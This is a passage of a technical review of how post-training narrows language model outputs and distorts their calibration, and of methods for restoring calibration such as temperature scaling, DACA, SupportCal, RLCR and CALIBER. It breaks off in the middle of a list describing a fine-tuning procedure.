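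| Accuracy | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 |

A target with equal rewards would have kept the ratio at 1.7 throughout. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the correct answers then earn hardly more than the average. If every outcome earned the same reward from the start, the ratio would not change. An objective with a KL penalty has a single best distribution, which the simplified learner would eventually reach, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable even with the penalty. Their result does show how training can first move away from that distribution when β is small and the rewards dominate the early updates.

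One method removes the feedback by dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the current batch of samples. Without a KL penalty, this makes an outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. On three tasks with a known list of valid hypotheses, models trained this way found 44%, 90% and 61% of them, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. The method requires outcomes that recur. If a model writes 16 different essays, each has the same share of the batch, so the division doesn't separate common themes from rare ones.

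An earlier LessWrong post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes the problem to the update rule. In its example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. PPO compares each reward with a running estimate of the average. Whenever "party" lowers the estimate, the next reward for "wedding" exceeds it again, so the same reward can keep updating the model indefinitely. The post proposes comparing the reward with the model's predicted reward for that particular word. Updates then stop once the model predicts both rewards correctly, and the probability of "wedding" settles at about 62%. This is the KL-penalized target for β = 1 and a reference model that gives each word 50%.

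The proposal had mixed results when tested on a tiny network that played the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, against its own previous moves. PPO quickly settled on the best strategy. The new rule kept the network's play varied, but results differed between trials, and the play may have been drifting towards random. One commenter objected that fluctuating estimates don't cause collapse. Another objected that people often want collapse, as when a robot must choose between shelving a box and injuring a coworker. The post's main author later thought that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

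Random sampling can reduce variety even if no output has an advantage. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideal update on right-or-wrong rewards multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which keeps their proportions. Real updates use a limited number of samples, so these proportions can shift by chance. For example, suppose a model starts with two answers at 50% each, and in every round it draws ten samples and adopts their frequencies as its new probabilities. Both answers are equally likely to gain, but an answer that doesn't appear in a round's samples drops to zero and can't come back. On average, the chance that two samples differ falls by a tenth per round, from 50% to about 6% after 20 rounds.

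Huang and colleagues saw entropy fall in this way both when they rewarded every response equally and when they penalized every response equally. They also point out that total entropy can fall without correct answers becoming less varied. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so a model loses entropy just by making fewer mistakes. They therefore penalize only changes in how probability is divided among correct answers. On competition mathematics with Qwen3 1.7B, this preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty with β = 0.3, with higher accuracy.

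### When the model cannot represent the target

As β approaches zero in RLVR, the target distribution approaches the reference model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. To sample from it, a model must predict how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct, as a twist function does. The model may be unable to predict this accurately for a long solution.

Dymetman uses a toy model, small enough to calculate exactly, to show what can happen then. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last digits match. The trained model chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so it can't check that it matches the first. The easiest way for it to be correct is to repeat one digit. At β = 0.2 it gives 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it gives 97% to 000 alone. The reference model with its errors removed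 would give about half of its probability to the other six correct sequences.

The textbook account of reverse KL does apply here, because the model can't represent the target. Minimizing the forward divergence instead keeps more variety, but the resulting model is correct only 39% of the time, barely above the reference model's 35%. A limited model has to give up either variety or accuracy, and training with a small β makes it give up variety.

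Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. A language model can look back at the first digit, so it doesn't have the toy model's limitation. But when Dymetman removed that limitation from the toy model, training from the reference model still collapsed at small β, even with exact gradients and no sampling noise. Although the model could now represent the target, its rapid early shift towards correct answers led it to a different distribution, much as the dynamics described by Sinha and colleagues would suggest.

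### If raters prefer familiar text

In RLHF, concentration can also enter through the reward. Suppose that people who compare two equally good answers slightly prefer the one with more familiar wording, a tendency known as typicality bias. The reference model's log-probability is a rough measure of familiarity, so the learned reward might be $R(y)=Q(y)+c\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $Q$ is the real quality and $c$ the strength of the bias. The target becomes

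$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}\;e^{Q(y)/\beta}$$

For equally good answers, this is the power distribution from the discussion of sharpening, with an exponent of $1+c/\beta$. If three such answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $c$ is 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 11, and the most familiar answer gets 99.6% of the probability. Without the bias, equally good answers would have kept the reference model's proportions.

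Verbalized sampling tries to avoid this with a prompt instead of retraining. The prompt asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes, with a probability for each. A model that tells the same joke whenever someone asks for one then has to come up with four others. The probabilities it writes are a form of verbalized confidence, so they may not match how often the base model would have told each joke.

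## What is gained and lost when a model's outputs become narrower?

In 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it often gave nearly the same answer every time, even at temperature 1. When they asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the most likely answer was usually 97. The model gave its most likely number a probability of about 10% to 70%, depending on the wording of the request. An older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. When the prompt imitated a Python session instead of a conversation, text-davinci-002 also spread its probability much more evenly, so it had not lost all ability to vary its answers.

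The model often answered the question "Are bugs real?" with a stock reply that there is no one answer. Even if someone changed a sentence in the middle of the reply, the model tended to reach the same ending, sometimes word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became gibberish rather than usefully varied. These examples somewhat overstated the effect, since a later check put the stock reply at about 36% and a reply beginning with "Yes" at 38%.

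Many people mistakenly blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's preference for the number 97. OpenAI had trained that model by SFT, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters gave the top score. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not share the preference. A comparison of the two with their base model on a handful of number prompts found no consistent ranking by next-token entropy. Text-davinci-002 may still have inherited some of its narrowness from RLHF, because the outputs it learned from came mostly from models that were already post-trained, but OpenAI has not published enough to settle this.

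Next-token entropy can also stay high when a model's outputs have narrowed. OpenAI once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties, whatever the prompt. Such a model can have many options for each word, yet all of them lead to the same event. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore measures the variety of token predictions separately from the variety of whole outputs, and reports that SFT and reward training affect the two differently.

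### Variety at each stage of training

To compare whole outputs, researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average distance between the embeddings measures how varied the outputs are. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used this method on versions of LLaMA 7B that summarized Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT, though they contradicted each other about as often. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but by a smaller amount.

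A stronger KL penalty lowered variety further. It should have raised variety, because it moves the target distribution closer to the more varied SFT model, so training probably did not reach that target. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in models trained to follow general instructions, but they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 7B along three training routes. They drew 16 outputs per prompt across 15 tasks. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

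| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. Log loss should produce this result when the training text is narrow. The Instruct model learned from more sources and lost more at the DPO stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, but the comparison doesn't isolate the data's effect, because Instruct's SFT started from the already narrow Think model and recovered part of the lost variety.

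The RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, may have kept their variety mainly because training changed them little. They solved 50 to 61% of grade-school maths problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. They may therefore not be good evidence that training on rewards does little harm to variety.

The loss of variety can be hard to see in a single output. On a story-writing task, the Think model's outputs were much more varied in vocabulary and phrasing than the base model's, but less than half as varied in meaning.

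### How much of the lost variety was mistakes?

A model that stops making mistakes loses variety even if its correct answers are as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real loss of alternatives by measuring variety again among correct outputs only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it was a real loss. The share that remained was 57 to 64% on mathematics and 38% on one set of programming tasks. On another set, HumanEval, it was less than 10%, so nearly all of the narrowing there came from the removal of faulty programs.

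The base model's extra variety can be worth little to someone who wants good outputs. If it writes 16 different stories and only two are good, the user has fewer usable stories than with a model that writes 16 good ones of four kinds. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) as finding that preference-tuned models keep more variety among their high-quality outputs.

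The gain in reliability is large. On grade-school maths problems, the Think model was right 93% of the time on a single try, and the base model 56%. Voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to about 80%, which was still below the Think model's single-try accuracy. Voting added only 0.4 points to the Think model's score because its samples were nearly all alike. In story writing, a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, although the post-trained models' stories resembled each other more. Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF models outperformed SFT models, both on text like their training data and on unfamiliar kinds.

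### When one answer is what the user wants

An early defence of text-davinci-002 was that OpenAI had trained it to answer requests as well as possible, and that sampling from everything a person might write is a poor way to do this. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's probability is 80%. If the model samples its answer, it says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, so it is right $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time, and the user cannot tell whether the answer they got is right. A model that always says "probably" gives the user better information.

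The "probably" answer has zero entropy, yet it expresses the model's uncertainty accurately. Low entropy is therefore different from miscalibration. An assistant that always gives the same pancake recipe has made no false forecast. It is miscalibrated only if someone reads its output frequencies as probabilities of something else, such as the chance that an answer is true, or if the task specifies a distribution that the outputs should follow.

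A model with high entropy can still be poorly calibrated. A model that answered "yes" and "no" equally often to every survey question would have the highest possible entropy, but its split of answers would usually not match the population's.

### Random numbers and games

A request for a random number specifies a distribution. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 for random integers from 0 to 10, comparing the base model with four post-trained versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 1,500 numbers from each model. The base models slightly favoured 7, but the post-trained models favoured it much more strongly, and their distributions were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform. In every version, the 70-billion-parameter model was less random than the 8-billion-parameter one.

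When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the overall frequencies became more even, and three of the four larger post-trained models came closer to uniform than their base model. But the post-trained models did this partly by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, which true random draws produce only about once in 650 tries. The base models, like true random draws, most often produced three repeats.

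A program can call a random number generator, so West and Potts also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

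| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-training | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best but were far from perfect. A real opponent could not read the probabilities and would have to infer them from past moves, so these scores are close to a worst case. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people are.

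Ordinary preference training has trouble teaching this kind of randomness because a reward that scores each answer separately doesn't penalize repetition. A rater who sees the answer "7" has no reason to mark it down, even if the model gives it too often. The same problem applies to jokes. In a 2023 test, more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes.

### Simulated populations

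Researchers sometimes use language models to stand in for survey respondents. Suppose half of a town's residents are under 40, and 70% of the younger half and 55% of the older half support a new tram line. Overall support is 62.5%. If a model gives the most likely answer for each simulated resident, each answer is the best guess about that resident, but the survey will wrongly show 100% support and no difference between the age groups.

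Tests by Plečko and colleagues showed that using a base model doesn't guarantee a good survey. In those tests, asking the model for the percentage directly worked better, and this method doesn't require varied samples.

A simulation also depends on the model answering as the person in the prompt would. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) tested whether post-training can damage this ability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time.

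Before this training, the models could answer from either side when the prompt told them to. As training went on, they chose the favoured side on almost all neutral prompts, and increasingly chose it even when the prompt asked for the other. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and on topics left out of the training. In most failures, the models could no longer identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view. They seldom recognized the right answer but did not give it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

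The training was one-sided by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of this ability ordinary assistants have lost. The damage appeared later in free-form answers, where some models that always picked the favoured option could still argue for the other side. The SFT experiment gave similar results on a smaller set of Pew survey questions, where the two sides were the majority views of different demographic groups. This task is closer to what a simulated survey needs, and the result means that describing the respondent in the prompt may not be enough to undo a narrow default.

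Results from Olmo 3 suggest the same, though less clearly. The Think model's answers were 78% less varied than the base model's on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that includes contested topics. But its answers still often contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected different points of view or just inconsistency.

### Creative writing and synthetic data

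Nobody can say what the correct distribution of poems about coffee is, so a narrow range of poems is more a matter of taste than of calibration. West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by a base model and two post-trained versions on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Readers' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If raters for RLHF have similar tastes, training on their preferences would favour pleasant, conventional poems. The test was small, with only five poems per model on each topic.

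The concern grows if different models converge on the same ideas, because users then can't get variety by switching models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

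Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better baseline. The original baseline, a similarity of about 0.11, came from answers to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison implied.

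They also re-examined the paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, though many rarer images also appeared. The answers are still very concentrated, but "time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose it. The high share of rivers could come from post-training or from an accurate model of human writing, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

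Rewording the prompt seems to recover some of the missing variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for an unusual metaphor, for instance by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot repair the loss of variety, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.

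Prompting helps less once the narrow outputs have become training data. If someone had built a dataset from ChatGPT's 1,008 jokes, each of the 25 most frequent jokes would have appeared about 36 times on average. A model that learned to predict this dataset well would tell the same jokes. The Think model's SFT data had a similar weakness because it came from only two models. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing on several different ones.

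### One try or many

Variety also matters when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 95% of the time and B only 0.01% of the time:

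| | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48% | 51% |

The trained model does three times as well with one attempt, but much worse with 128 because it has almost stopped producing the solution to B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossing pattern in models trained with RLVR. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but their base models did better with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

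Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. The first claim describes their measurements, but the second is harder to establish. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so whether a solution counts as "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained with public recipes of the time, and they call for longer training and better exploration to get past the limit they observed.

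Rewarding correct answers does not require a loss of coverage either, since the target distribution for RLVR makes even the rare solution to B more likely. The loss must come from how training approaches that target. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss to training for too long. This fits Yue and colleagues' own experiments, where success on one attempt kept rising during training while success on 256 attempts fell.

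*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the proposed limit, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning outperformed power sampling, which also suggests that the training does more than sharpen the base model. But they didn't test success over many attempts, so their comparison cannot show whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models could not.

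Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, could solve problems that its base model could not. In Olmo 3, the same kind of training caused the largest loss of variety. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to solve new problems while its solutions to each one become more alike.

Results with fewer attempts are mixed. With 16 attempts, all the Olmo 3 models solved 94 to 97% of the grade-school maths problems, so post-training did little harm there. On HumanEval, the Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

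How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 128 attempts and use one that passes. Someone who asks for medical advice has no such test, so a model that gives the right answer twice in 128 tries doesn't help them.

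## Can calibration be kept or restored after post-training?

The simplest repair leaves the post-trained model unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2017, divides all of a model's scores by one number, τ, chosen to give the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, assigns 95% to its chosen option, splits the rest evenly over the other three, and is right 75% of the time. The chosen option is 57 times as probable as each of the others but should be only nine times as probable, so τ = ln 57 / ln 9 ≈ 1.84. Dividing by τ keeps the options in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

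Isotonic regression is more flexible. It adjusts confidences to best fit the results on labelled questions, without letting a higher original confidence end up below a lower one. If answers with a confidence of 90 to 95% are right only 20% of the time, their confidences may all be changed to 20%. The method also works on confidence that a model writes in words.

Wu and colleagues fitted such a curve to the stated confidence of five models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000. The score in the table is their answer-or-abstain score, which is zero for a model that never answers. The last column shows what each model would score if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, calculated from its accuracy in their main test.

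| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Score before | Score after | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 3.6% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 64.2% | 6.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 60.7% | 1.7% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 1.5% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 84.1% | 1.8% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The correction removed nearly all of the calibration error and the large losses that came with it. But the corrected confidences were only about as useful as a single constant confidence, so they hardly helped to decide which questions to answer. That similarity to a constant may be why the method needed few labels. For GPT-oss-120B, 50 labelled questions gave an ECE of 6.3%, about the same as 1,000 did, though ten left it at 23.9%.

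### What rescaling cannot restore

Suppose a base model assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers and 50% to the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. Post-training then raises every confidence to 99% without changing the answers. A correction that uses only the confidence can restore calibration by lowering 99% to 70%, the overall accuracy, but it has to give both halves the same confidence. In the earlier split of log loss, the calibration part falls to zero, but the refinement part stays at 0.61 nats, compared with 0.51 for the base model.

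A correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. A curve fitted to Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA would lower most of the model's confidences to around 20%, but the model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly in Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Using the base model as a guide

Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine, but the base model may provide a calibrated reference without them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model to choose the post-trained model's temperature, τ, from unlabelled questions. They found that simply picking the τ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's in KL divergence makes the post-trained model underconfident.

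Copying the base model's confidence to the post-trained model causes problems on questions where the two give different answers, because that confidence estimates whether the base model's own answer is correct. If a calibrated base model is right 60% of the time and post-training raises accuracy to 70%, the copied confidence will be ten percentage points too low on average.

Disagreements between the two models also distort the fit. Suppose the post-trained model gives "yes" 95% and the base model gives it 30%. Raising the temperature moves the 95% towards 50% but never below it, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature. With any number of options, the best temperature for a single question is infinite only when the post-trained model's average score, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than its plain average score. Luo, Wang and colleagues state too broadly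 that it is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share. For example, if four options have scores of 10, 9, 0 and 0, and the base model gives the first two 20% and 80%, the weighted average is 9.2 and the plain average is 4.75, so the best temperature is finite.

Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where the base and post-trained models agree. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, it cut the ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7%, though it had only a small labelled set for each subject. The reference model can also come from another developer. With the Gemma 3 12B base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, which contains medical entrance exam questions, fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

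DACA discards a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, found a median disagreement rate of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of word problems. When they added disagreements back at full weight, calibration improved until about half were included and then got worse. Their method, also called SupportCal, gives each disagreement its own weight:

$$w=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(a)}{\max_k p_{\text{base}}(k)}\times c$$

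Here $a$ is the post-trained model's answer, and $c$ is the average of the same ratio over a few other base models. If the base model assigns 40% to its own choice and 30% to the post-trained model's choice, the ratio is 0.75. With $c=0.8$, the question counts as 0.6 of an agreement. If the base model instead assigns 80% to its own choice and 4% to the post-trained model's, the ratio is 0.05, so the weight is at most 0.05.

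| Average ECE | MedMCQA (12 models) | MathQA (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected probabilities | 31.9% | 26.4% |
| Stated confidence | 38.3% | 52.2% |
| Averaging over orders of the options | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| DACA | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| SupportCal | 5.1% | 5.7% |

SupportCal improves on DACA by much less than either method improves on no correction. SupportCal selects the other base models that most support the post-trained model's answers, so their support is not fully independent evidence. Both methods need a fixed set of options, and both produce a single temperature, which adds no information about which answers are doubtful.

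*BaseCal* (2026) takes the confidence for each answer from the base model. The base model reads the question and the post-trained model's answer, and its probabilities for that answer replace the post-trained model's. Another version avoids running a second model every time. It learns to convert the post-trained model's last internal state into the base model's, then applies only the base model's output layer.

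### Asking the model

After the companies behind the leading assistants hid token probabilities, researchers began asking models to state their confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared this stated confidence with the share of ten samples that gave the same answer. On trivia, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling for both ChatGPT (0.068 against 0.140) and GPT-4 (0.024 against 0.078). On science exam questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence was little better than sampling when it gave one guess (0.234 against 0.256), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered ECE to 0.065. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not improve calibration.

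There were exceptions, such as Claude 1, whose stated confidence was worse than sampling on the science questions when it gave one guess. The winner's curse in small samples also slightly biased the comparison in favour of stated confidence. But doubling the number of samples for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference, so this bias does not explain the result.

The advantage of stated confidence has not held up in general. In the SupportCal tests, it was worse on average than uncorrected option probabilities. The twelve models Wu and colleagues tested had ECEs of 49 to 84% on SimpleQA but only 3 to 14% on medical exam questions, where they were right 75 to 92% of the time and high confidence was mostly justified. Asking for three candidate answers still helped on SimpleQA, raising Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to −0.25, though the model would have scored higher by never answering.

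Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger model on much harder questions. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have given a better Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.35.

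The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them from shared proof strategies. The choice of problems also exaggerates the overconfidence, because selecting the highest estimates from a larger pool tends to select those that are too high.

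A model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* uses a method that reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then adjusts its internal activity so that the stated confidence matches that estimate. This substantially lowered calibration error in every model tested. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise concludes that training a model to state its confidence mostly improves how it puts an existing signal into words, and reports fewer overconfident errors with no loss of accuracy.

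### Adding a Brier term to the reward

The ceiling on DPO's log-probability gap mainly limited further damage. A more direct change is to make accurate confidence part of the reward. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model write an answer and then a confidence $q$. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that result. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

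$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so answers that are more likely to be correct get a larger reward. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance, the model does best by giving the first and stating 60%, for an average reward of 0.36 rather than 0.16. The model can still give the same answer every time, as under an ordinary reward, but this reward also encourages it to state how uncertain that answer is.

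Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the 60% answer would earn −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero. Replacing the Brier term with log loss fails even with the reward for correctness, because the 60% answer would earn $0.6-0.673=-0.073$, still less than the deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper score whose penalties are bounded, if the reward for correctness is large enough.

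The Brier term therefore doesn't change which answer is best, but it does change how strongly training favors that answer. At a stated confidence of $q$, a correct answer gets $2q$ more reward than a wrong one. The difference is 1.9 points at 95% confidence and only 0.1 at 5%, so the training signal may be weaker on questions the model rarely solves.

In practice, the loss in accuracy was small. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. They then tested it on six other datasets.

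| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and the responses were less than half as long. The same kind of analysis barely helped the model trained only on correctness, lowering its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several mutually exclusive answers.

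### Confidence before and after reasoning

Confidence stated before reasoning can save the computation of a long attempt, while confidence stated afterwards can take the attempt into account. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state both. It penalizes the squared error between the first confidence and the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and between the second confidence and whether the particular attempt is correct. Correct answers earn a separate reward.

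They argue that the forecasts made before and after reasoning each need their own training target. The argument is stronger for the forecast made after reasoning. Before reasoning, the best forecast is the success rate, whether the target is the average of many attempts or the result of one, and averaging only reduces the noise. After reasoning, a target averaged over all attempts would train the model to give a forecast that doesn't depend on the reasoning it has just written.

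On held-out mathematics problems, the second number had an ECE of 0.028 in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.092 for RLCR trained under the same conditions. Accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 78.9% when training used only a correctness reward. The researchers also used these problems to choose which checkpoint to report for every method, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new problems. On SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time, ECE was 0.296 for CALIBER and 0.546 for RLCR.

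Swapping the two targets gave mixed results on the mathematics problems but raised ECE on the other three datasets, for both the 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one. The targets therefore seem to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

### More training on questions with answers

Another option is to train with log loss again after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four RLHF or DPO models to predict the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. ECE fell from between 14 and 20% to between 2 and 7%, compared with 6 to 11% after temperature scaling, and accuracy rose slightly. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the fine-tuned models' responses to the originals' in 46 to 62% of comparisons, so the fine-tuning did not seem to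 undo the effects of preference training.

On a different set of science questions, fine-tuning was much better than temperature scaling for two of the models, about equal for one, and slightly worse for the last. The new questions also had lettered options, so this was not a severe test of generalization.

A second version also trains on the text of the questions, which raised accuracy much further, from 62% to 83% in one model. To limit overconfidence, it alternates between two steps:

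1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculate the accuracy in each bin.
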